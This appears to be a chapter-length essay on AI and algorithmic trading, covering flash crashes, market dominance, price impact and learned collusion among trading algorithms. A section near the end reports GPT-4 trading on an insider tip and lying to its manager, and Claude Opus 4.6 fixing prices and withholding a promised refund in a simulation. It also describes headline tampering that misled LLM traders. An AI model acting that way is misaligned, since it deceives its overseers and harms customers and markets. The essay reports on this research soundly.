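Johnson and colleagues found that the sizes of the shortest events followed a different statistical pattern from those of longer ones. They concluded that markets had entered a phase in which machines traded only with each other, and suggested that many algorithms using similar strategies caused the extreme moves.

The count is better supported than this explanation. One large order can produce the same pattern by using up the offers at ten successive prices, even if a person took an hour to decide to send it. Golub, Keane and Poon, who studied similar events in 2012, put much of the blame on intermarket sweep orders, which let a trader take the offers on one exchange without that exchange first checking for better prices elsewhere. If they are right, the rules of the market and the division of trading among many exchanges matter more than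 any contest between programs.

An event this short also doesn't have to cause a large loss. The price may return to its earlier level before many people have traded, and an exchange can cancel the worst trades. But the count shows that a human supervisor cannot protect against the first second of a crash. If a program can do unacceptable damage within that second, only an automatic limit can prevent it.

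### What unread code adds

People wrote the code behind both Knight's loss and the 2010 crash, so speed alone is enough to cause large losses. Code that nobody had read would mainly make the problem take longer to diagnose.

How much this matters depends on whether the firm waits for a diagnosis before it stops the program. Suppose that a faulty program loses F dollars a minute, that diagnosis takes D minutes, and that stopping a healthy program costs S dollars in lost business. If p is the probability of a fault, stopping at once is cheaper on average when

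p × F × D > (1 − p) × S

Suppose a faulty program would lose $10 million a minute, diagnosing it would take ten minutes, and stopping it needlessly would cost $1 million. Waiting for the diagnosis could lose $100 million, so the firm should stop the program if it thinks there is more than about a 1% chance of a fault. Its engineers don't need to understand the code to do this. Knight's engineers should have disconnected SMARS before studying it.

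If the loss is $10,000 a minute, then by the same calculation the firm should keep trading unless it is about 91% sure of a fault. If the engineers have never read the code and need an hour to diagnose a fault instead of ten minutes, letting it run meanwhile costs $600,000 instead of $100,000. The longer diagnosis also lowers the threshold for stopping at once to about 63%, so a firm with unread code should switch it off on weaker evidence, and will more often do so needlessly. Reading the code is therefore likely to save a larger share of the loss when losses grow slowly than when they grow quickly.

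A program's holdings also remain after it is stopped. Knight at least knew it didn't want any of its $6.65 billion of positions. A program that designs its own strategies may have bought one oil company's shares and sold another's short, so that it would lose little if oil shares fell generally. If the staff don't recognise that the two positions offset each other and sell only the first, they are left with a bet that the second company's price will fall.

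An AI agent could shorten the diagnosis, since it can search a large program in minutes and suggest a repair. But the people in charge would then have to decide whether to install more unread code while the market was open. Knight tried a familiar repair, going back to the old version, and it spread the fault to seven more servers.

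## Whether one trading system could take over a market

For part of one morning in 2012, Knight's faulty program accounted for more than half of the trading in 37 stocks and lost a great deal of money. People who warn that an AI trader could take over a market usually mean more than a large share of trading volume. They may mean that it would earn most of the profit, own most of the assets, set prices, or control the supply. A trader can do one of these without the others.

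### Who dominates markets now

Trading volume is already quite concentrated. Citadel Securities, a large market maker, executes more than 23% of US share trading and about 30% of trading in options on US shares, according to its own web pages *Equities* and *Options*. (An option is a right to buy or sell at a fixed price.) Its rival Jane Street accounted for more than 10% of North American share trading in 2024, according to Global Trading's *Jane Street took 10% of US equity market in 2024*.

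A market maker can handle a fifth of a market's trading without owning much of the market, because it may sell in the afternoon what it bought in the morning. It also earns little on each trade. US investors traded an average of $824 billion of shares a day in 2025, according to Rosenblatt's *US Securities Volumes*. If Citadel Securities handled 23% of that, its trading revenue for the year, including some from options and other markets, came to less than three cents per $100 of shares it traded.

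Profit is harder to compare, because most trading firms publish little. Sen (2026), reporting for Reuters from documents and unnamed sources, gives the 2025 trading revenue of four large firms. Hedgeweek's *Non-bank trading firms surge* (2026) gives totals of $114 billion for specialist trading firms and $260.7 billion for banks, or about $375 billion together. The shares below are rough because they combine the two sources.

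| Firm | Trading revenue in 2025 | Share of the $375 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Jane Street | $39.6 billion | 11% |
| JPMorgan | $35.8 billion | 10% |
| Hudson River Trading | $12.3 billion | 3% |
| Citadel Securities | $12.2 billion | 3% |

Jane Street's revenue nearly doubled from $20.5 billion in 2024, and the firm has only 3,500 employees. But that revenue includes gains on its stakes in private companies such as Anthropic, so it overstates what the firm made by trading. The firm's lead is also less secure than it looks. *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026) reports that the firm lost about $15 billion in July, though it had still made more than $40 billion by August 2026.

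The firms that manage the most assets trade comparatively little. BlackRock manages more than $10 trillion, mostly for clients, and much of it follows an index. Citadel, which has the same founder as Citadel Securities, is one of the most profitable hedge fund companies in the world and manages about $71 billion. The world's listed shares are worth well over $100 trillion.

The clearest modern case of one buyer setting prices in a huge market is Japan's central bank, which in the early 2020s held about half of all Japanese government bonds and kept the ten-year interest rate below a ceiling it chose. It could do this because it creates the yen it spends, which no trading firm can do. Private traders can move prices for shorter periods. Bloomberg's *Jane Street’s India Revenue Shrank Before SEBI Trading Ban* (2025) reports that India's market regulator has accused Jane Street of misconduct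 in India, which the firm disputes.

A trader corners a market by gaining control of the supply of something that others have promised to deliver. Suppose traders have sold contracts to deliver 100 tonnes of a metal next month, and someone buys those contracts along with nearly all the metal available for delivery. The sellers then have to buy the metal from the person they owe it to, at whatever price that person asks.

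The Hunt brothers came close to taking over the silver market. In 1979 they and their partners bought enormous amounts of silver and contracts for future delivery, much of it with borrowed money. The price rose from about $6 an ounce at the start of the year to nearly $50 in January 1980. The exchanges then limited how much one trader could hold, and the main New York silver exchange stopped accepting orders that opened new positions. By late March the price had fallen below $11. The Hunts could not meet their margin calls, which are lenders' demands for more security, and banks had to lend them more than $1 billion to prevent wider failures. The brothers drove the price up without special forecasting skill, and they lost control when the exchanges changed the rules.

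Traders have dominated a market for an hour, or one commodity for a few months. No private trader seems to have taken a lasting majority of the volume or profit in a large, open market, although Citadel Securities' share of options trading is high enough that one can imagine it happening.

### Two percent a day

The usual argument that an AI would do better relies on compound growth. In online discussions of AI risk, people have suggested that a good AI could make 2% a day by anticipating what other traders will do. At that rate, $1 million would grow to about $147 million after a year of 252 trading days (1.02²⁵² ≈ 147), about $21.6 billion after two years and about $3.2 trillion after three.

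A fund run by people came fairly close to that rate for six months. Situational Awareness, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, bets on companies that gain or lose from AI. It returned 439% between January and June 2026, according to The Business Times' *Citadel buys most of hedge fund Situational Awareness’ stock holdings* (2026). That is about 1.4% per trading day. Then AI shares fell, and the fund's portfolio lost 67% in July, according to IBTimes UK's *Jane Street Still on Record Pace After $15 Billion July Loss* (2026). An investment of $100 in January would have been worth $539 at the end of June and $178 a month later.

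Claims that AI systems already earn such returns deserve suspicion. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Sury describes research on trading agents built from language models. These agents can show returns of thousands of percent on old data, but the best of them lose at least half their performance on data from after the model's training, because the model had effectively memorised the outcomes in the old data.

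But suppose the 2% is real, and the AI makes it by buying shares worth four times its capital each day and earning 0.5% on them. With $3.2 trillion, it would have to buy almost $13 trillion of shares a day. Rosenblatt's *US Securities Volumes* (2026) puts all US share trading at a record $1.12 trillion a day in February 2026. The AI's profit in its third year would also be more than eight times what all banks and specialist trading firms together earned from trading in 2025, so its growth must slow long before then.

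### How a trader's own orders eat its profit

The main reason it slows is market impact. Researchers have found that when someone buys an amount Q of a share whose daily volume is V, the price rises on average by about

impact ≈ k √(Q/V)

where k depends mostly on how volatile the share is. This is called the square-root law. An order four times as large moves the price only twice as far, but the higher price applies to a larger order, so the total cost is eight times as large.

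Call the trader's edge e. This is how far it expects the price to move in its favour, before counting the effect of its own orders. If it pays the impact on every share it buys, its profit is

profit = Q (e − k √(Q/V))

The profit is largest when Q/V = (2e/3k)², and it falls to zero when Q/V = (e/k)². With an edge of 0.5% and a k of 2%, the most profitable order is about 2.8% of daily volume, and an order of 6.25% earns nothing. The table applies this to a share with a daily volume of $1 billion.

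| Order as a share of daily volume | Order size | Impact | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1 million | 0.06% | $4,400 |
| 1% | $10 million | 0.20% | $30,000 |
| 2.8% | $27.8 million | 0.33% | $46,300 |
| 4% | $40 million | 0.40% | $40,000 |
| 6.25% | $62.5 million | 0.50% | $0 |
| 10% | $100 million | 0.63% | loss of $132,000 |

At the most profitable order size, price impact cancels two thirds of the trader's edge. Any larger order makes less total profit, so a trader with a hundred times the capital can't make a hundred times the profit from this stock.

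Suppose, generously, that the AI has the same edge in every US share on every trading day. If total volume is $1 trillion a day, it should trade about $28 billion of that, for a daily profit of $46 million. That comes to $11.7 billion a year, a little less than Citadel Securities' revenue in 2025.

Starting with $1 million and trading four times its capital, the AI would at first grow by nearly 2% a day, because its orders would be tiny compared with the market. After about two years and two months, it would have roughly $7 billion and its orders would have reached their most profitable size, so more capital would not increase its daily profit. At the end of the third year it would have about $16 billion, instead of the $3.2 trillion it would have if its early growth rate had continued. If it traded only the share in the table, it would stop compounding at about $7 million.

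The formula simplifies the cost in two ways that partly offset each other. It ignores the fact that the first shares in a large order cost less than the last. Under a square-root law, the average price impact of buying is two thirds of the final impact, so if buying were the only cost, the best order would be 6.25% of daily volume. The formula also leaves out the cost of selling, which the trader usually has to do later and which moves the price against it again. If selling costs as much as buying, the best order is about 1.6% of daily volume.

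The trader can't avoid much of this by buying slowly. Spreading an order over four days means comparing it with four times the volume, which halves the square root. But prices also swing about twice as far over four days as over one, which doubles k, so the two effects cancel.

### Evidence for the square-root law

Much of the earlier evidence came from the private records of particular funds, which may not be typical. For *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, Sato and Kanazawa (2024) obtained records of every order on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019, with labels that let them follow individual trading desks. When a desk sent several buy orders or several sell orders in a row, they treated these as parts of one large order and measured how far the price moved.

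They then fitted the exponent separately in 2,299 sets of data, one for each heavily traded share in each of two periods. An exponent of 0.5 is a square root. The average was 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071, and simulated data with an exponent of exactly 0.5 produced almost the same figures. The result was similar for 1,293 active trading desks, so the same law appears to hold for desks with very different strategies.

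Sato and Kanazawa also found that k was on average 0.84 times a share's daily volatility, so a k of 2% suits a share whose price typically moves by about 2.4% a day. When they averaged over trading desks instead of shares, this multiplier was about 1.5, which would cut the maximum profit in the table by about two thirds. The shape of the law is therefore much better established than the cost of any particular order.

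*The "double" square-root law* (2025) gives evidence from the same exchange that orders themselves cause most of the price movement. Each small part of a large order moves the price roughly in proportion to the square root of its size, and this movement then fades with time. Together, the small parts reproduce the square-root law for the whole order. There is some doubt about the cause because people tend to buy when they have good news, which would have raised the price anyway. If this explained the whole pattern, the trader's orders would not cause its costs.

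The law also describes averages. On a bad day, other traders may withdraw their offers, as they did in May 2010, and an order that normally costs 0.3% could cost many times more. The law doesn't hold for very small orders, whose impact rises in proportion to their size. Very few people have placed orders worth several weeks of a share's volume, so any calculation about such orders is extrapolation.

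Successful traders behave as if they face a limit of this kind. Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund earned an average of about 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, according to the journalist Gregory Zuckerman. The company stopped accepting outsiders' money, returned what they had already invested, and for years kept the fund at around $10 billion by paying out its profits. At 66% a year, $10 billion would grow to about $1.6 trillion in ten years. The owners had a strong reason to let the fund grow if they thought it would keep earning that much.

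### Rivals, counterparties and lenders

Market impact would limit an AI trader even if other traders didn't adapt to it, and in practice they do. They can't see its code, but they can see prices and orders, and they may notice that someone buys certain shares every morning at ten. If they buy those shares a minute earlier and sell them to the AI at a higher price, they take some of its profit.

Small losses of this kind matter because the maximum profit is proportional to the cube of the edge:

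maximum profit = (4/27) × (e³/k²) × V

A rival who reduces the edge from 0.5% to 0.4% cuts the maximum profit by almost half. A system that can rapidly write new strategies could replace the ones rivals have learned to exploit, which is probably the best reason to think that writing code quickly would help a trader dominate. But rivals can buy similar AI systems, and a system that tests thousands of strategies will also accept many that worked only by luck.

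Another limit comes from the people who lose. Suppose a market maker thinks a share is worth $10 and offers to sell it for $10 plus s. A fraction p of buyers know that the share will soon be worth L more. The market maker loses L − s on each share it sells to them, and gains s on each share it sells to everyone else. It breaks even when

p (L − s) = (1 − p) s, which gives s = pL

If L is five cents and a fifth of the buyers are well informed, the market maker has to add one cent. If three fifths are well informed, it has to add three cents, so each informed buyer's profit falls from four cents a share to two. Ordinary investors also pay the extra, and some will trade less or leave, which raises p again. If only informed buyers remained, s would equal L and they would earn nothing.

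The informed trader's profit ultimately comes from these ordinary investors, so a trader who drives them away loses its source of income. Some would stay even at poor prices. For example, a pension fund has to invest its members' contributions, and a farmer may want to fix the price of a harvest. They might go on paying a dominant trader for a long time, but high charges would attract other market makers.

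As the AI trades on its forecasts, prices also become more accurate. If it knows a $10 share is worth $11, its purchases help push the price towards $11, and the opportunity disappears. An investor who buys the share later gets a fairer price without doing any research. The AI then needs new information or new mistakes by others to profit again.

Borrowing money adds another limit, which can take effect suddenly. Situational Awareness faced margin calls by late July 2026, Doherty and colleagues report. It sold most of its $16 billion of shares in public companies to Citadel in less than 24 hours, at a 10% discount, according to The Daily Upside's *Citadel’s Flagship Fund Delivers Standout Gains After Buying Situational’s Distressed Book* (2026). One of its main holdings, the cloud computing company CoreWeave, then rose 47% in five trading days. Citadel's flagship fund, which had been roughly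 flat for the month, ended July up 5.9%.

The fund may have been right about many of these companies in the long run, but its lenders' patience mattered more. An AI could borrow less, though it would then grow more slowly. With an edge of 0.5% a day and no borrowing, $1 million would become only about $43 million in three years, even if the AI's trades did not move prices.

### When AI traders beat people

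So far the AI's edge has been an assumption. In *The Limits of AI Trading*, Dou, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model to study where that edge would come from and when it would be larger than people's. They presented the model in July 2026 at a conference of the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US organisation of economists.

Traders in the model repeatedly buy and sell one asset. Its true value v is random and independent in each round. A trader who buys x units at price p earns

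(v − p)x − (γ/2)x²

where γ sets the cost of trading larger amounts. Some participants, called noise traders, buy or sell for reasons unrelated to value, so the price reflects both the information of the others and random demand.

Human traders receive private, imperfect estimates of v. Naive traders use their own estimates properly but don't consider what the price reveals about everyone else's. If a naive trader thinks the asset is worth $12 and the price is $10, he doesn't ask whether others know something he has missed. Sophisticated traders take this into account and also try to predict what the AI traders will do.

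The AI traders have no private information. Through trial and error, each learns a rule for how much to buy at each price. It keeps estimating how much profit every available rule produces, and chooses the better rules more often while occasionally trying the others. Dou and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, all the AI traders end up with the same rule, even though they start with different ones. It is the rule a perfectly rational investor would follow if she knew only the price.

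In this model, the most sophisticated humans always earn more than the AI. They know the price, as the AI does, and also have private information. They also trade less aggressively than they otherwise would, so the AI can learn less from the price.

Naive humans beat the AI in many cases. If their private estimates are very accurate, they do better by using them directly than the AI does by studying a noisy price. If the estimates are very poor, little information reaches the price and the AI has almost nothing to learn. The AI wins only when the estimates are moderately accurate and there is little enough noise trading. In one illustration, humans make up 60% of the traders, half of them are naive, v has a standard deviation of 1, and γ is 1. Naive humans then always win if the standard deviation of noise trading is above 0.30. If it is below 0.15, there is always some middle range of accuracy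 in which the AI wins.

The AI traders also reduce each other's profits. Each one is too small to affect the price alone, but because they all follow the same rule, they buy and sell together and move the price against themselves. As their number grows without limit, each trader's profit approaches zero. This is a good reason not to expect every firm that buys an AI trader to get rich.

The model by Dou and colleagues is much less informative about a single dominant AI, because it deliberately leaves out market power in order to compare the skill of AI and human traders. They also assume that the AI has no private information, or in some versions weaker information than people have. The proof that the best humans always win relies on this assumption. A real AI could read every company report, follow shipping records, and estimate sales from satellite photographs of car parks. It would then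 resemble the model's sophisticated humans more than its AI traders. So the result is better evidence that a trader needs information others lack than that people will keep their advantage.

### A much better forecaster

Believers in the takeover scenario can object that the calculations above give the AI too small an edge. If the maximum profit rises with the cube of the edge, doubling the edge to 1% multiplies the profit by eight. Raising it to 2% multiplies the original profit by 64, to about $3 billion a day across all US shares. A share with a k of 2% typically moves by about 2% in a day, so an edge that large would require nearly perfect knowledge of tomorrow's prices. The AI would also have to place orders equal to 44% of the market's volume, and other traders would have to keep dealing with it on the same terms. Still, the square-root law alone does not rule out very large profits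 for a good enough forecaster.

A stronger version of the reply assumes that the AI can forecast further ahead. Suppose it can tell that a share will be worth 5% more in six months. With a k of 2%, its best order is nearly three days' worth of volume, and the profit on a share with a daily volume of $1 billion is about $46 million. Averaged over the wait of about 126 trading days, that is $367,000 a day, about eight times the $46,300 it could earn from daily forecasts with an edge of 0.5%. Long-term forecasts can therefore support much larger investments. Situational Awareness made bets of this kind and managed about $20 billion with some 20 employees.

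Slow forecasts give little feedback. A trader who makes one forecast a day can tell skill from luck within months, but one who makes two a year may need decades. The AI can forecast thousands of shares at once, but share prices often rise and fall together, as those of AI companies did in July 2026, so thousands of forecasts may amount to only a few independent ones. The AI's owners and lenders would therefore have to trust it with very large sums before they had good evidence of its skill.

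The AI could also trade in bonds, currencies and commodities. A human firm must hire and train specialists for each market, but an AI firm can run more copies of its system. If all other markets together offered nine times the opportunity of US shares, the earlier $11.7 billion a year would become about $117 billion. This is about three times Jane Street's record revenue for 2025 and almost a third of what all banks and trading firms earned. The AI would be by far the largest trader in the world, but it would still earn less than half of the profit.

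A small market is much easier to dominate. Under the square-root law, moving a price by 10% when k is 2% takes an order worth 25 days' volume. That is $25 billion for a share with a daily volume of $1 billion, but only $25 million for one with a daily volume of $1 million. Small shares tend to be more volatile, so the amount needed for them may be less. The trader might still not make money by moving the price, since it would have to find someone to buy what it holds.

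Brokers and exchanges can see how much the AI trades and holds, so reading its code would do little to reveal whether it was becoming dominant. The Hunts' lenders did not need to understand the brothers' thinking to demand more margin. Reading the code could help explain why the system is profitable. If it relies on pushing prices, or on secretly accumulating a scarce commodity, its owners may be able to find this in the code before the profits make them reluctant to look.

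Another objection is that a very capable AI could earn more by founding a company than by trading. If it could predict which company will develop a successful drug, it could profit from buying the shares only until their price reflected the drug's prospects. If it could invent the drug itself, it would have something new to sell, and its profit would not be limited to what other traders are willing to lose. The recent history of trading firms fits this argument fairly well. Part of Jane Street's record revenue came from its stakes in AI companies, and when Situational Awareness sold most of its public shares, it kept a stake in Anthropic worth about $5 billion.

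The objection gives less reason to expect that no AI will try to dominate a market. Founding a company takes staff, customers, permits and often years of work, while a trader needs only an account, data and some capital. An AI might therefore trade first to raise money for something else. Its owners also choose what it may do. If a trading firm gives its AI a profit target and access to an exchange but no laboratory, the AI will look for profit in the market even if inventing drugs would pay far better.

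## Price manipulation and collusion by learning algorithms

Market impact takes part of the profit of a trader who predicts prices, which limits how much that trader can profitably trade. This limit doesn't apply in the same way to a trader who manipulates prices, because manipulation makes money by moving them.

It is hard to profit from manipulating a price, because a trader who pushes it up by buying usually pushes it down again by selling. Suppose that buying 10,000 shares raises the price steadily from $10 to $11, so the trader pays an average of $10.50 a share. If selling them brings the price steadily back to $10, the trader also receives an average of $10.50 a share, and loses money on fees.

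To make a profit, the trader needs other people to follow, or a second bet on the same price. The rise to $11 might attract investors who buy whatever has gone up. If they also buy 10,000 shares, the price reaches $12, and the trader can sell on the way back to $11 for an average of $11.50, making $10,000. The followers also paid $11.50 on average, so they lose $10,000 when they sell and the price falls from $11 to $10.

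The second bet might be a contract that pays $100,000 for every dollar by which the share price ends the day above $10. A trader who holds it can afford to lose a few thousand dollars on the shares. Traders can also deceive people directly, by spreading false rumours or by placing orders they mean to cancel, as Sarao did.

A program that learns by trial and reward can find such methods without any concept of manipulation. If it happens to buy heavily when followers are active and earns more than usual, it raises its estimate of what heavy buying is worth in those conditions and does it more often. But it has to learn in a market that reacts to its orders. Recorded prices don't react, so a program trained only on them can't learn that its purchases attract followers.

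In his May 2024 speech, Hall imagined two such systems, which he called Val and Flo. Val estimates what assets are worth and buys the underpriced ones. Flo predicts what other traders are about to do, and will sell an underpriced asset if it forecasts more selling. Flo can profit from sudden shifts in supply and demand, which hurt Val, so it might learn to amplify them. Hall particularly worried that this behavior might appear only when a shock hit the market.

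### Two routes to collusion

Trading algorithms that learn can also keep their profits high by competing less. Suppose two speculators both know that a share is worth $1 more than its price. The price rises by 10 cents for every 1,000 shares they buy, and both pay the final price.

| | Shares each buys | Price rises by | Profit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 3,333 | 67 cents | $1,111 |
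| Both hold back, as a cartel would | 2,500 | 50 cents | $1,250 |
| One holds back, the other doesn't | 2,500 and 3,750 | 62.5 cents | $938 and $1,406 |

Both speculators earn more by holding back, but everyone else sees a less accurate price, 50 cents below the share's true value instead of 33 cents. Either speculator could make a one-time gain of $156 by breaking the pattern. If the other then competes in every later round, the one who broke it loses $139 a round, so the losses exceed the gain after two rounds.

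People usually need to talk to each other to collude. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tests whether learning programs do too. It simulates a market in which the programs are speculators who receive information about the asset's value. The other participants are a market maker, noise traders, and long-term investors who pay little attention to news.

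The programs used Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. Each keeps a table with an estimated payoff for every action in every state of the market. After each round it updates the entry it used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the next state)

Here α is the weight on new experience and δ is the weight on future profit. Nothing in the formula refers to other traders. The program mostly picks the action with the highest estimate, and experiments less over time.

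*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein 2026), a paper for a European Central Bank conference, compares the programs' profits with those under full competition and under a perfect cartel. Profits were well above the competitive level when the market had little noise or a lot, but not in between. According to Hall, they almost equalled those of a perfect cartel in some settings. In the example above, that would mean earning close to $1,250 instead of $1,111.

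With little noise, the programs learned a price-trigger strategy: they traded cautiously while the price stayed within a certain range and aggressively once it left that range. The programs can see the price but not each other's orders. In the example, a speculator who breaks the pattern pushes the price up by 62.5 cents instead of 50. The extra 12.5 cents stand out if random orders normally move the price by a cent, but not if they move it by 50 cents. In that case, the programs can't tell a rival's larger order from chance, and the threat of punishment stops working.

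When there was a lot of noise, the programs made a mistake that happened to be profitable. Suppose a program correctly values an aggressive order at $1,200 and a cautious one at $1,150, and α is 0.1. By bad luck, an aggressive order loses $1,000. Leaving future profit aside, the program's estimate for aggressive orders drops to 0.9 × 1,200 − 0.1 × 1,000, or $980. The program now prefers the cautious order and rarely tries the other again, so it may never correct the error. Aggressive orders involve more shares and lose more when the price moves the wrong way, so programs abandon them after bad luck more often than they abandon cautious ones. When all the speculators make this mistake, they each earn more. Goldstein and his co-authors call this "artificial stupidity". Goldstein told Fortune (2025) that under both mechanisms the programs stop trading aggressively and benefit from it in the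 long run.

Both routes to collusion reduced liquidity and made prices less informative, but they call for different remedies. A firm might remove a price-trigger strategy by hiding past prices from the program, but this would not correct the learning mistake. Making programs simpler may not correct it either, since that kind of collusion comes from learning badly.

An article on an early version of the study in Knowledge at Wharton, the magazine of Dou and Goldstein's business school, gives further conditions for both routes. The price-trigger route requires that there be fairly few informed speculators and that long-term investors play a large part in setting prices. The other route requires programs with similar biases, which Dou and his co-authors expect if firms build their traders on the same underlying models. The study has not finished peer review, though in July 2025 the *American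 Economic Review* invited Dou and his colleagues to revise and resubmit it.

### Traders that plan ahead

Programs of this kind react to past results. A planning program also predicts how its actions will change the market, so it can take a loss now to set up a larger gain later. The same three researchers gave their speculators this ability in a second study, which Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) described for general readers in October.

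The idea behind it is older than AI trading. *Market bubbles and crashes* (2008) describes a 1990 model by De Long and co-authors, inspired by successful investors such as George Soros. In the model, speculators who receive good news know that the first price rise will attract trend-following investors. They therefore buy more than the news justifies and sell to those investors later. Well-informed traders in this model can thus push prices away from the right level instead of pulling them back towards it.

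*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a simulated market with three important groups. The first buys after prices rise and sells after they fall. The second consists of arbitrageurs, who would normally trade against a mispricing but can do so only to a limited extent. The third is a small number of informed speculators. If the speculators can act together, they buy aggressively until the price is well above the asset's value, then unwind their positions together. They can do the reverse after bad news.

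Acting together is harder here than in the first study, for two reasons. Once the price is far too high, each speculator has an incentive to sell before the rest, so a plan to wait breaks down. And if one speculator refuses to take part at the start, a large bubble may not form, and without one the others can do little to punish the refusal.

In simulation, the planning programs overcame both obstacles without communicating. They used a more complicated version of the price-trigger rule. In Goldstein's example, the asset's true value rises, the programs push the price above that value, and then they wind down their positions until price and value meet again. They profit at the expense of the trend followers. The programs without planning did not produce this pattern.

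This amplification appeared when trend following was strong. That condition matters because in a market with few followers, or with well-funded traders ready to sell into the bubble, a program that pumps up a price is mostly left holding overpriced shares. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) adds some theoretical support by deriving the same amplification for learning agents that trade against an automated market maker, a program that sets prices by formula. In that setting, the behavior the agents settle into depends partly on where they start, so the same programs might trade harmfully in one market and harmlessly in another.

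That paper also argues that a regulator needs statistics that depend on the order of price changes. One example is the variance ratio. The variance of two-day price changes is twice that of one-day changes if each day's change is independent of the last, and more than twice if rises tend to follow rises. A high ratio doesn't prove manipulation, since trend followers can cause one on their own, but a regulator could use it to decide where to look.

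### From the simulator to the exchange

A simulated market has a handful of speculators, fixed rules and as much learning time as the researchers want, whereas traders in real markets face many competitors, including new arrivals with different methods.

Having more traders makes collusion harder to sustain, though perhaps less than one would expect. With ten speculators in the earlier example instead of two, each would earn $250 a round by holding back, while one who stopped holding back would make $756 in that round. Competition would then reduce each speculator's profit to $83 a round, so it would take four rounds of punishment instead of two to make the deviation unprofitable. A newcomer that hasn't learned to expect punishment is a bigger threat to collusion than the number of traders.

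Learning time is a serious objection only when trading is slow. In a 2020 study of pricing algorithms by Calvano and co-authors, programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle into stable behavior. At one round per trading day, 500,000 rounds would take almost 2,000 years. At one per second, they would take about 21 trading days, if the market stayed the same for that long. A firm could train its program in a simulator first, but the program would then have learned to cooperate with simulated rivals and might not cooperate with real ones.

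Goldstein replies that experiments with AI are more reliable than experiments with people, because people may behave differently in a laboratory, whereas an algorithm has no information about whether it is in one. He therefore considers the results quite credible for real markets. But real markets differ from those in the experiments, even if the algorithm is the same, and his own results show that the algorithm's behaviour depends on how noisy the market is. The studies are good evidence that collusion and manipulation can arise without anybody intending them, but much weaker evidence of how often they do.

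Nobody has shown learned collusion between AI traders on a real exchange. Goldstein points out that researchers have no data on which firms use which algorithms, so they could hardly detect it. In 2024, Hall mentioned a survey in which the Dutch market regulator found that trading firms used machine learning widely, but mostly simple statistical methods, with reinforcement learning still a prospect. He also understood that firms used deep learning to look for trading signals, then fed them into more predictable algorithms. But by 2023 the SEC had already approved a Nasdaq system that uses reinforcement learning to make adjustments in real time.

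The best real-world evidence comes from a study by the economists Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu of German petrol stations that appeared to have adopted pricing algorithms. Where two stations had the local market to themselves, profit margins rose by more than a quarter if both adopted an algorithm, but did not rise if only one did. The increase took about a year to appear, as one would expect if the algorithms were learning. But petrol stations post their prices openly and have few rivals, and the researchers had to infer which stations used algorithms from the pattern of price changes.

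Learning traders may also do some good. Banerjee and Szydlowski model a market in which investors have strong reasons to share risk, for example because one owns too much of an asset and another too little. Q-learning traders make money and prices become more volatile, but the average investor can still end up better off. Higher volatility alone therefore doesn't show that the programs have harmed anyone.

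Officials have become more worried. In 2024 Hall described his speech as a thought experiment and said he wasn't seeing these risks in the market. In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, according to Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. In November 2026 he warned about collusion, liquidity and volatility, Jakubowski reported. A few days later Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said that self-learning algorithms could manipulate and destabilise markets, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. Neither man is reported to have named an actual case.

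### Language models that break the rules

A language model might be expected to manipulate markets less than a Q-learning program, which has no information about the law. The language model's training data includes the laws against manipulation, or at least a great deal of writing about them.

In the best-known test, from 2023, researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had GPT-4 manage a portfolio at a simulated company under pressure to improve its results. A colleague passed on a tip about an unannounced merger. The model had been told that management disapproved of trading on such information, and it often acknowledged the problem in its notes. In most runs it bought the shares anyway, then told its manager that it had based the decision on market trends or other public information. Nobody had instructed it to trade on the tip or to lie.

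GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the researchers had built the scenario to make misconduct tempting. Later tests suggest that the problem didn't disappear with better models. In February 2026 the testing company Andon Labs reported on a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 ran a vending machine business, with instructions to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. The model arranged common prices with competing AI sellers and promised a customer a refund that it didn't send. The test didn't involve trading, and "whatever it takes" is a bad instruction, but many firms' profit targets amount to something similar. The collusion also involved an open proposal, which is legally worse than anything Dou's programs did.

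Language models can also be manipulated. Three researchers at the University of Liechtenstein built ten trading models that rated shares by the tone of news headlines, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street’s AI race is fuelling new fears of crowded trading*. All ten made money over 14 months, but all were misled by small changes to headlines that a human reader would barely notice. In the worst case, tampering with the news about one share on one day cut a model's total return by about 18 percentage points. If thousands of investors come to use the same model, a manipulator might need to deceive only that model to influence all their trades.

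Hall was cautiously optimistic about teaching a trading system the rules. He suggested training it on the regulator's rulebook, as Anthropic trains its models to follow a written "constitution". The training would have to continue, because a system that keeps learning may forget the rules. He also wanted tests of whether a system values compliance itself or has merely learned to avoid being caught. This is hard to test because both kinds of system behave identically when they expect someone to check.

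### Intent and agreement

Much of the law on market abuse depends on what people meant to do. The main US securities statute forbids a series of trades that moves a price if the purpose is to induce others to buy or sell. To prove price manipulation in US commodity markets, the authorities have traditionally had to show that the accused specifically intended to create an artificial price. Whether an order counts as spoofing likewise depends on what the trader intended when placing it. Under US law, collusion requires a contract, combination or conspiracy, and setting prices in parallel without one is generally legal.

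The code of a conventional trading algorithm can provide evidence of its user's intent. In 2015, the futures trader Michael Coscia became the first person convicted under the US ban on spoofing. The programmer who wrote his software testified that Coscia had asked for large orders to act as decoys. If a program learns to place such orders by itself, there may be no such request to testify about. A reviewer of a Q-learning trader would find a short update formula and a table of numbers, with no label identifying manipulation.

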